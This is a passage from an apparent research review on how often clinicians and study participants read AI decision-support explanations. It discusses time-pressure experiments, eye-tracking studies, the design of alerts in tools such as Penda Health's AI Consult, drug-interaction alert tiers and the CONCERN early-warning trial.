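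Time pressure appears in nearly all of these accounts, but mostly as a description of the setting, and other factors could also explain the non-use. The ward rounds were hurried, and the decisions were someone else's to make. The rural clinics had long queues, and most patients did not need a diagnosis. The emergency physicians were constantly interrupted, and the sepsis score was late. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to vary the time available while keeping the alerts, the stakes and the decision-maker the same.

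## Experiments on time pressure and attention to explanations

In a hospital, a busy hour can bring more patients, sicker patients and different staff as well as less time. Logs record these changes together, so neither the day-shift launches of CONCERN nor the workload regressions from New York can isolate the effect of time pressure. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who works under a time limit and give everyone the same cases. Any difference between the groups must then come from the time limit or from chance.

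Most experiments on time pressure record only people's answers and how long they took, so they don't measure whether people read the explanations. Other experiments have tracked attention to explanations directly, but without varying the time available.

### Sick aliens and a 60-second timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked paid online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules. Participants might have to combine two rules, for example that an alien with brain fog also had low blood pressure, and that low blood pressure with thirst, bloating and migraine called for tranquillisers. Two medicines were valid for each alien, and the better one accounted for more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the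 other valid one and 0 for anything else.

A simulated AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason, such as low blood pressure. It recommended the better medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The time pressure came from a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, shown next to a clock for the whole session. The timer turned red at zero, but nothing else happened. Participants earned $7, and the top performer in each group earned $3 more.

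In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers or without them. The table gives averages from Swaroop and colleagues. "Bad advice" means recommending a wrong or inferior medicine.

| Help from the AI | Timer | Seconds per alien | Score | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
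| Advice with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

People who saw the advice with the puzzle accepted much more bad advice under the timer, but their scores hardly fell. The scores of people without the AI fell far more, so the advice added 0.23 to the score with a timer and 0.11 without one. Relying on the AI when time was short was reasonable in this game, since someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.70.

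Swaroop and colleagues did not measure attention to the reasons, and participants' acceptance of bad advice is a poor indicator of it. The one-line reason could help a participant confirm that a medicine was valid, but not that it was the better of the two. A participant who read the reason, checked it against the rules and accepted an inferior medicine would still count as relying too much on the AI. Because all the advice came with a reason, the experiment can't show whether participants under time pressure would have done worse without one.

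An earlier experiment in the same paper partly failed. In it, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timers. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle accepted 51% of the bad advice without the timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. Participants who had worked through a block with the timers stayed fast when the timers disappeared. If hospital staff do the same, comparing one nurse's busy and quiet shifts would understate the effect of time pressure, because habits from the busy shifts would carry over to the quiet ones.

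### Pressure before and after the advice

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the time participants had to give a first answer and then, after seeing the AI's suggestion, a final one. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, which varied by task. Less time for the final answer usually made people follow the AI less. These results concern the answers people chose, not whether they studied any reasons for the suggestion.

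Anchoring could explain both findings. People tend to start from the first answer they see, and adjusting away from it takes effort. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. Time pressure would then keep them close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. An older experiment fits this account for cases where the AI's answer comes first. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) had 479 participants, most of whom saw an AI prediction with each case and had between 10 and 25 seconds to answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, people with more time relied less on the prediction and more on their own knowledge.

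The evidence for this account is not conclusive. In the alien experiment, people who answered first also accepted slightly more bad advice under the timer, although the increase was small and could be due to chance.

If time pressure makes people more likely to stick with the first answer they have, override rates are an even worse measure of whether they read explanations than they already seemed. A doctor who gets a drug alert has already chosen the drug, so a rushed doctor should be more likely to keep the order. A nurse who sees a risk score before visiting the patient starts with the tool's answer, so a rushed nurse should be more likely to accept it. Both may have skipped the explanation, but in the data the doctor would appear to have ignored the tool and the nurse to have trusted it.

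In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The study measured reliance by how far participants moved from their own estimates towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's figure. Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports 0.49 and 0.55 for what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one result.

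The difference is small in practice. If a participant's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, the participant would settle on 49.6% at a reliance of 0.48 and on 50.8% at 0.54. The direction of the difference also does not fit easily with Cao and colleagues' finding, since these participants had their own estimates to fall back on.

*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect as settled, citing seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. It uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance. Participants built small web applications with AI tools of their choice in either one hour or four, and a valid measure should give higher scores to the one-hour group. This is a sensible way to check a measure, but the result can't also be evidence for the effect, because a null result would count against the measure. The seven studies don't include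 the one by Cao and colleagues, whose results point partly the other way.

"Time pressure" also covers very different situations. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment with limits of 15 and 4 seconds. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person could read about 16 words in 4 seconds, with no time left for anything else. A programmer with an hour has time to read any explanation but may prefer to spend that time writing code.

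### Where people look

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 paid online participants predict people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw an AI prediction with an explanation were not significantly more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone. They may have read the explanations without getting anything useful from them, or they may not have read them, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Eye tracking can help because it records where someone looks and for how long.

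Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure. A large screen then showed a fictitious AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physician could change the prescription. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

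The physicians made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the difference to the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a clear difference.

Unsafe advice may still affect attention to explanations. Ninety-four is a quarter more than 75, and Nagendran and colleagues say their sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. The physicians did look at the explanations, which got three to six times as much gaze as would be expected by chance from their size on the screen.

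The explanations also gave physicians little help in spotting unsafe doses, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The unsafe doses were extreme too, and an intensive care physician can recognise a wildly wrong dose without knowing which variables were important to the AI's recommendation, just as the doctor in the clarithromycin example might already know about the interaction.

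After the session, the physicians gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4. For each of the four types, the ratings did not correlate with how much the physicians had looked at the explanation. A clinician can find an explanation useful after a single glance, or dislike one after struggling through it. Praise for a tool's explanations in a staff survey is therefore weak evidence that staff read them.

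Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied decisions made without time pressure. In their study, 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, reviewed six suggested changes to a nursing schedule. They did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without, in an order that varied between participants.

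When reasons were shown on the screen, participants spent a median of 63.5% of their looking time on the schedule, compared with 71.2% without reasons, and 23.7% on the suggestions, compared with 18.8%. They accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a shallow use of explanations, in which the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own check of the schedule.

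The average times are consistent with that. Participants looked at the three main parts of the screen for about 162 seconds in total under both conditions, but about 14 of those seconds went to the box with the suggestions and reasons instead of elsewhere. That is a little over two seconds for each of the six suggestions, which is long enough to read a reason of a few words. The short reading time may reflect short text more than shallow reading. The changes in absolute time were not statistically reliable, and a study of 16 people could have missed a modest effect on acceptance.

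Three participants did not notice the reasons, although these were in plain view and nobody was hurrying. Others said the reasons made them more willing to follow the advice, but the acceptance figures don't support this.

### An instruction hidden in the explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that some participants read little. In the online study, participants saw data about 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction and made a final choice. The main analysis covers 283 people, of whom 72 got no explanations and the rest got explanations as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

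In part of the study, the researchers hid a test in one of the explanations, an instruction to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed the hidden test.

The figure is weak evidence about explanations in general, and Spillner and colleagues call the test "too well hidden". The test was attached to the easiest of the 15 cases. Every participant who saw it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed, so they had hardly any reason to read further. Some may also have read the instruction and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

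Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. This didn't mean they were careless, since final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The slower choices were probably less accurate because people spent longer on the cases they found difficult.

Participants spent 54% as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. This held after controlling for the type of explanation and the time spent on the first answer.

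### Reading when the tool disagrees

The 54% figure includes participants who had no explanation to read, and they were not clearly different from the others in this respect. Some of the extra time after a disagreement must therefore have gone into reconsidering the case. The figure does not by itself show that people consult explanations mainly when the tool contradicts them, although that would fit Gregor and Benbasat's review and the accounts of the clinicians in rural China.

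The results still imply that people spent more time on the explanation when the AI disagreed with them. A text explanation made the final choice take about four times as long. If someone would take 4 seconds after a disagreement without an explanation, they would take about 16 with a text, so the text adds 12 seconds. After an agreement, the same person would take about 2.2 seconds without the text and 8.7 with it, so the text adds 6.5. By this estimate, agreement roughly halves the time spent on an explanation.

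Spillner and colleagues could not assign disagreement at random, because it depended on each participant's first answer, and people probably disagreed with the AI more often on hard cases. Nagendran and colleagues had better control because they showed different physicians the same patient with either safe or unsafe advice, but their clear result was for attention to the recommendation. The evidence so far suggests that disagreement makes people look again at the case and the advice. It is plausible that disagreement also makes them look at the explanation, but the evidence for this is weaker.

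If disagreement does prompt people to open explanation panels, overall open rates should be low even when people use the panels well. Let d be the share of cases in which the tool disagrees with the user:

open rate = d × (open rate after disagreement) + (1 − d) × (open rate after agreement)

If a tool disagrees with its users in 10% of cases, and they open the explanation panel in 40% of those cases and 2% of the rest, the overall open rate is 5.8%. If the tool improves and disagrees in only 5% of cases, the rate falls to 3.9%, even though users' interest in explanations hasn't changed. To distinguish this from growing indifference, a hospital would need to know what users thought before they saw the score, which logs rarely contain.

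Doctors override most drug alerts and, on ward rounds, seldom seem to read them. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that disagreement is enough to make users read explanations. Nearly every alert conflicts with the doctor's choice, because it appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so under this theory doctors should read alerts carefully and often open the details.

The likely reason is that disagreement matters only if the tool has a fair chance of being right. In the student study, the switching rates imply that the AI was right in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it contradicted a participant. For a doctor whose alerts have a positive predictive value of 5%, being contradicted is much weaker evidence of a mistake. In the earlier rule, disagreement raises p when the user has reason to believe the tool, but does little when the tool objects to everything.

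Users who read explanations only after disagreeing with the tool have nothing to prompt them to look further when they and the tool make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examines this false confirmation. A good explanation could help here if it exposed a weak reason for an answer that seemed obviously right.

### From a test session to a working shift

These studies do not establish how much time pressure reduces the reading of explanations. Of the three groups, only Swaroop and colleagues varied the time, and they, unlike Nagendran and colleagues and Rollwagen and colleagues, did not track attention. It is reasonable to expect people to read less when they have to answer in half the time, but any estimate of the drop would be a guess.

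The time pressure in the alien experiment was also mild and rather pleasant. At the average speeds, participants who saw the advice with the puzzle could treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the timer and 29 with it, and treating more aliens was part of the goal. In a clinic, the number of patients depends on who turns up, and patients also interrupt. A doctor who hurries one case to reach the next may have to answer later for any resulting mistake.

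Higher stakes could make professionals read more than volunteers do. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who made diagnoses with AI support took longer when the researchers raised the stakes, a moderate effect. Experience could help or hurt. Emergency staff train to make risky decisions quickly, as *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) points out, but they also rely on mental shortcuts that can fail. A specialist may see from one word that an explanation is wrong, or may be sure enough to skip the explanation.

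Other features of the experiments probably made participants more attentive than they would be in practice. The physicians in the simulation suite wore cameras on their faces and carried a laptop in a rucksack, which made it hard to forget they were being studied. They saw six patients in about an hour, and the advice for two of them was dangerous. That is a higher rate of obvious errors than on any ward, and a single session can't reproduce months of irrelevant alerts.

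The largest difference from an explanation panel is that the explanations were already on the screen. Participants could glance at one before deciding whether to read it, whereas someone facing a closed panel has to decide before seeing any of it. Three of 16 people missed a reason printed directly under the advice, and more would presumably miss one behind a link. Attention in these experiments is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often the same people would open a panel. Swaroop and colleagues leave it to future work to test how time pressure affects people who have to click to see the AI's input.

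## Studies that changed where and how the explanation appears

In the experiments on time pressure, the explanation was already on the screen, but the designer of a deployed tool has to decide whether and how to show it. The designer can show it by default or only on request, in a window that blocks the screen or behind an unobtrusive icon, and while the user is deciding or later. The designer can also do this for every alert or only for severe ones. Comparing two versions of a tool gives better evidence about these choices than studying a single version.

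Most of the studies that changed an interface counted what people did in response to the alert, such as cancelling an order, but did not record whether anyone opened or read the explanation. An increase in these actions could mean that more people read the explanation, but it could also mean that more people noticed the alert or that the software made it harder to get past.

### Open by default or on request

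*The anatomy of decision support during inpatient care provider order entry (CPOE)* (Miller, Waitman and colleagues, 2005) reviews ten years of building decision support into WizOrder, the order-entry system at Vanderbilt University Hospital, including teaching material for clinicians to use as they worked. A randomised trial published the same year tested the effect of making such material more visible. It added seven features to WizOrder, most of them educational. Clinicians in the control group could reach the new material from a menu, while those in the other group saw a highlighted link whenever relevant material was available.

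The researchers counted how often clinicians could have opened the educational material and how often they did, which gives an open rate. Clinicians used the material more when the link was highlighted. Both groups had the same content, so the highlighted links must have helped by being easier to notice or quicker to reach. The result may not carry over to alerts, since doctors may be less interested in educational material than in the reason for a warning.

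Even interested users can miss details when the link to them doesn't look like a link. *Redesign of a computerized clinical reminder for colorectal cancer screening* describes a laboratory test of a prototype with a timeline of the patient's earlier results. Clicking a green box opened the details of an abnormal test, but only one of the primary care clinicians recognised this. The researchers suggested making the box look like a button or labelling it with what it opened. If a hospital had installed the prototype unchanged, its logs would have shown an open rate near zero because clinicians didn't realise they could click the box.

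Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has used two versions of AI Consult, a tool that checks patient records for mistakes using a large language model. The first version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, while the later one gives it unasked. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and often works without a doctor. In the first version, from February 2024, the clinician clicked a button and chose which part of the visit to get feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits.

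That is a high rate for something people have to request, though it presumably includes clinicians who asked only about the notes and never about the treatment. Penda's reviewers also found many cases in which clinicians did not follow correct advice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically. The two versions never ran side by side, so nobody knows how much the automatic display added. Korom and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians followed advice more often when it appeared automatically, but this again measures whether clinicians acted on the advice, not whether they read it.

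### A pop-up or a quiet sign

The new version of AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can click to see the reason or leave alone. Red appears as a pop-up that shows the reason, and the clinician has to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

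Penda's earliest design had only the red pop-ups. Testing showed that many useful comments were not important enough to justify an interruption, so the designers added the bell. They added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software generated alerts but hid them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

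Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red" to see whether clinicians were acting on the pop-ups. In these visits, the last response for some part of the record was still red, usually because the clinician had not fixed the problem. At the start, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the pop-ups were making little difference. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

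That fall cannot be credited to the pop-up, because Penda made other changes too. In the early weeks, red alerts did not always appear, and slow responses could make advice arrive too late. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. Most clinicians improved, but those with the highest rates slipped back towards the end.

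The left-in-red rate has the same weakness as an override rate. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate could mean clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and chose not to act. A better measure of voluntary reading would be how often clinicians opened the yellow bells, but the paper's main results don't include it. Clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's 155,450 responses with a thumbs up or down, so they gave at least that share some attention.

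Data on openings would be useful because yellow alerts were far from trivial. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour assigned to the relevant part of the visit. It includes visits by clinicians who could not see the colours.

| Last colour | How the tool shows it | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
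| Yellow | Bell that the clinician may open | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | Pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

More than half of the visits that ended with a yellow for treatment contained a treatment error, so a clinician who never opened a bell would have missed many comments about visits with real problems. But a third of the green visits also contained a treatment error, and pairs of physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately, so the colours and the physicians' ratings are both imprecise.

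In a later trial focused on patients' outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They introduced no extra incentives to use it. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinical officers did not, and the adjusted difference was not significant.

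An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Following specific written advice is fairly good evidence that a clinician read it, although clinicians might sometimes have done the same without reading it. The panel rated more than nine-tenths of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases of full compliance, at least 521 of the other 805 responses (65%) were unjustified. By contrast, reviewers of drug alerts have often found most overrides reasonable.

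Both Penda studies compared the tool with no tool, so neither can show what would have happened if the red alerts had appeared as bells or the yellow alerts as pop-ups.

A passive visual aid can change behaviour in some circumstances. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) examined records of 184,694 emergency patients from before and after a hospital added one to its ordering screen. Unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology, but did not change significantly for medications.

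Horng and colleagues measured orders rather than where people looked, and had no comparison group with a pop-up. Duplicate orders are also an easy case for a visual aid, because the only reason for the warning is that the order already exists, and a user can take that in at a glance. A list of the factors behind a sepsis score takes longer to absorb, so a passive display of it might work less well.

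### At the moment of decision or later

The clearest contrast in timing comes from a tool at Facebook that checks code for likely bugs (Distefano and colleagues, 2019). Programmers fixed the problems it reported far more often when the warnings appeared during code review, when colleagues check a change before it goes into use, than when they appeared in a separate list.

A programmer whose code is under review still remembers it and already expects to revise it, while someone working through a list has to recall or reconstruct what the code was for, and may not have written it. In the earlier rule, the list raises c because understanding the warning takes longer. It may also lower p, since programmers have less reason to suspect a serious bug in old code that has run without trouble. This complicates the comparison, because the warnings in the two displays may not be equally important. The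 outcome was also the number of fixes, so it is unclear whether programmers left the warnings on the list unread or read them and chose not to act.

Penda found that a delay of a few minutes could make advice unwelcome. In an early design, AI Consult checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and it was awkward to take it back, so the designers moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field. Some clinicians still got the advice too late because they wrote up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

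Like the junior doctors on ward rounds, these clinicians risked having to reconsider a decision in front of someone else, which they could avoid if the advice came earlier.

The right time to show information depends on what the user wants it for, so earlier isn't always better. In the interviews for *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure*, some emergency physicians wanted a summary of the patient's data at the start of the visit, some while choosing treatment, and others when deciding whether the patient could go home. All of them said they would be more likely to open the tool if a passive prompt appeared early in the visit. Such a prompt would let each physician return to the tool when it was useful. But the physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and logged use could differ.

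### Every alert or only the severe ones

Hospitals often sort drug-interaction alerts into tiers, with pop-ups for the most severe and less intrusive displays for the rest. The evidence usually cited for tiers comes from Paterno and colleagues (2009), who compared two hospitals using data from 2004. According to the summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, both hospitals checked orders for interactions, but only one sorted the alerts by severity. Clinicians there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital.

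A rate of exactly 100% is a doubtful measure of attention. Busy people seldom agree with a warning every time, but they will appear to if the software doesn't let them continue. Some design advice recommends blocking the most dangerous combinations in this way. If the top tier at this hospital did so, the 100% rate is evidence that the block worked, but doesn't measure whether anyone read the reason. The two hospitals may also have differed in their staff and patients.

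Labelling alerts by severity does little if the alerts themselves are poor. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner, and false alarms arose partly because the software checked for interactions over too long a period. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests most of the overrides did not worry them.

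*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* calls severity tiers one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but finds no consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant", while others have proposed five. The experts consulted also pointed out that severity depends partly on the patient and on whether the drug has an easy substitute, information that the companies supplying the ratings don't have. A hospital that adopts tiers therefore has to check which alerts end up in the top tier.

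### Making people stop

Designers can make a prominent alert harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that nearly blocked orders for a risky drug combination. The alert changed prescribing, but the trial ended early after some patients' treatment was delayed.

Suppose the patient in the clarithromycin example has a serious infection and the alternatives are unsuitable. With an ordinary pop-up, the doctor can read the reason, decide to pause the cholesterol drug and continue. If the software blocks the order, the patient has to wait while the doctor finds someone who can release it. Blocks are most useful against mistaken orders, but the software often can't distinguish these from orders placed for a good reason, where blocks do the most harm. A block also doesn't require the doctor to read the explanation. A doctor whose order is blocked may simply try another drug without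 finding out what was wrong with the first.

Milder demands for attention, such as asking clinicians to acknowledge an alert, can also cause problems. While testing AI Consult, Penda found that acknowledging a red alert about one part of the visit could trigger a check of another part that the clinician was still typing. The unfinished text then produced another red alert, and acknowledging that one could restart the cycle. The engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check. Clicking to acknowledge an alert is also weak evidence of attention, as are the longer dwell times at Duke for alerts that took several clicks to close.

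Another approach is to make people think before they see the tool's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that do this and found that people accepted wrong advice less often than with ordinary explanations, but liked the interfaces less. In a workplace, where staff can complain about a tool or find ways around it, that dislike could matter as much as the improvement.

The alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues later tested the same idea by having some participants answer before they saw the AI's advice. When timed, these participants accepted less of the bad advice than people who saw it immediately, but they worked more slowly and their average score per alien was only slightly higher. At each group's average speed and accuracy, a person working for 20 minutes would treat about 22 aliens and score 17 points by answering first, or treat 29 and score 22 points by seeing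 the advice immediately.

Whether the slower method is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The game had no penalty for choosing a wrong medicine, while a clinic might accept seeing fewer patients to avoid prescribing a dangerous one. The method would add nothing to a drug alert, because the alert already appears after the doctor has chosen, but it could suit a risk score. Neither experiment measured how often people using a deployed tool open a closed explanation panel.

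### What prominence costs

People are more likely to see the reason for an alert when it is prominent, but each extra pop-up is another thing to dismiss. In a hypothetical hospital, software produces 100 alerts a week, ten of which matter. Staff would read 10% of the reasons if they were behind unobtrusive icons. They would read 80% of the reasons in pop-ups if pop-ups were rare, but only 20% if every alert triggered one.

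| Display | Pop-ups a week | Important reasons read |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert a quiet icon | 0 | 1 |
| Every alert a pop-up | 100 | 2 |
| Pop-ups for the ten alerts that matter | 10 | 8 |
| Ten pop-ups, only five of which matter | 10 | 4.5 |

In the last row, staff read four of the five important reasons in pop-ups and an average of 0.5 of the five behind icons. Even with this poor selection, they read more important reasons than when every alert is a pop-up, with a tenth of the interruptions. The advantage would shrink if staff noticed that half of the pop-ups were irrelevant and began to skip them. If they read only 30% of the pop-ups, they would read two important reasons a week, no more than when every alert was a pop-up.

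No study has measured all of these rates in one hospital, and the drop from 80% to 20% is an assumption. The evidence on override rates suggests that repetition and poor accuracy may reduce attention to alerts more than the total number of alerts does. Ten accurate pop-ups about new problems should therefore reduce attention less than the same irrelevant pop-up shown ten times.

Amusa and colleagues describe two hospital warning systems that differed widely in how many alerts they sent and how nurses responded. A system at Duke, reported in 2019, produced 175,357 advisories, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Some patients had more than 100 advisories in a single day. COMPOSER, a sepsis model in San Diego reported in 2024, sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all of these promptly and usually accepted them.

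Both systems used the same general kind of message in the health record, so the difference can't be due simply to the format. It also can't be attributed to the number of warnings alone, because the models, hospitals and patients differed too. The Duke system often warned about stable patients, and a nurse would have had reason to ignore such a warning even if it had been the only one that day.

### A short reason first, details one click away

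The usual advice on alert text is to give the main reason in under ten words and put the details behind a link, which limits how much users have to read in each alert. Marcilly and colleagues also recommend matching the alert's colour, position and intrusiveness to its severity. Severe alerts should appear where the user is already looking, and minor ones can go at the side or in a combined list. Software that requests a reason for an override should offer three or four short choices, five at most, so that users don't have to type.

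The advice is sensible, but a shorter alert saves time only if it keeps the words the user needs, and a ten-word limit doesn't ensure that. Marcilly and colleagues collected reports of alerts with too much text, but also of short alerts that told clinicians so little that they had to search for the rest in other tabs or small pop-up notes. "Clarithromycin with simvastatin: risk of severe muscle damage" has eight words and identifies both drugs. "Antibiotic interacts with existing medicine" has five, but the doctor has to click to find out which medicine it means. The interaction warnings at Johns Hopkins Bayview were closer to the second example because they named only drug categories.

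The evidence for the advice comes mostly from problems that arose when designers ignored it. Marcilly and colleagues compared the 58 published principles with a list of faults reported in real and test systems. Thirty-four principles matched at least one fault directly, nine matched after the team broadened them, and 15 matched none. Both the ten-word limit and the principle of putting critical facts first had matching faults. The team points out that usability researchers tend to publish faults rather than successes, so the reports could not show that following a principle helps. Nearly all the principles' lead authors had also worked on at least one of the studies that supplied the faults, so the two sets of sources overlapped.

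Later research has not filled this gap. Only eight of the 43 papers in the systematic review *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements* addressed interface design. Amusa and colleagues found that reports of deployed prediction models often leave out what the interface looked like, which makes it hard to compare displays across hospitals. The 14-word reason in the Detroit sinus infection alert is a promising example of short text, but prescribers did not have a longer version for comparison.

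Two trials show that suitable studies are feasible. Del Fiol, Haug and colleagues randomised clinicians to infobuttons that led either to a specific topic or to a general overview, and recorded the number and length of the sessions. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription* describes a crossover trial in Geneva, in which the same participants used two ordering screens with different displays of alerts. A crossover design compares each doctor's behaviour on both screens, so a few unusually diligent readers can't skew the result. However, habits from one screen may carry over to the next, as they did when the timers disappeared in the alien experiment.

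A trial of the standard advice could randomise clinicians to a short reason with a link, the full explanation in the alert, or the short reason alone. It would need to record openings, dwell times and orders. Reviewers would also need to judge whether each decision was right, because a low open rate alone wouldn't show whether clinicians needed the details. If clinicians with the link rarely opened it but decided as well as those with the full text, the short reason would be enough for most cases. If they decided worse, the details would belong in the alert itself.

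## Whether non-use does harm, and how regulators have treated it

An unopened explanation does harm only if reading it would have led to a better decision. The trial of CONCERN, an early warning system whose icon opens a Detailed Prediction Screen, found fewer deaths among patients whose care teams had the tool. If staff seldom opened the screen, patients may have benefited from the rest of the tool without it, but the trial did not test that.

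### What the CONCERN trial compared

Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems in the northeastern United States. On 37 units, nurses and prescribers saw the coloured icon and could double-click it for the explanation. On the other 37, they had neither. The researchers had first planned a study without randomisation but changed the plan before it began, which makes the result more trustworthy. Hospital policies on how to respond to deteriorating patients stayed the same in both groups.

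The analysis covers 60,893 hospital encounters. The table compares the intervention group with usual care, adjusting for age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses and site.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.644 | 0.532–0.778 |
| Sepsis | 0.925 | 0.861–0.993 |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 1.249 | 1.093–1.426 |
| Length of stay | 0.914 | 0.902–0.926 |

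The first ratio corresponds to the reported 35.6% lower risk of death. In the intervention group, 181 patients died (about 5.5 per 1,000 encounters), compared with 265 in the usual-care group (about 9.5 per 1,000). Rossetti and colleagues describe stays as 11.2% shorter, but a ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%.

The two death counts include only patients whose first bad event was death. The analysis stopped following each patient at the first event, so someone who was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there appears to count as a transfer. Unexpected transfers were about 25% more common in the intervention group. Earlier transfers may well have saved lives, but this way of counting could also explain part of the gap in deaths. Comparing all deaths, including those that followed another event, would show how large that part is.

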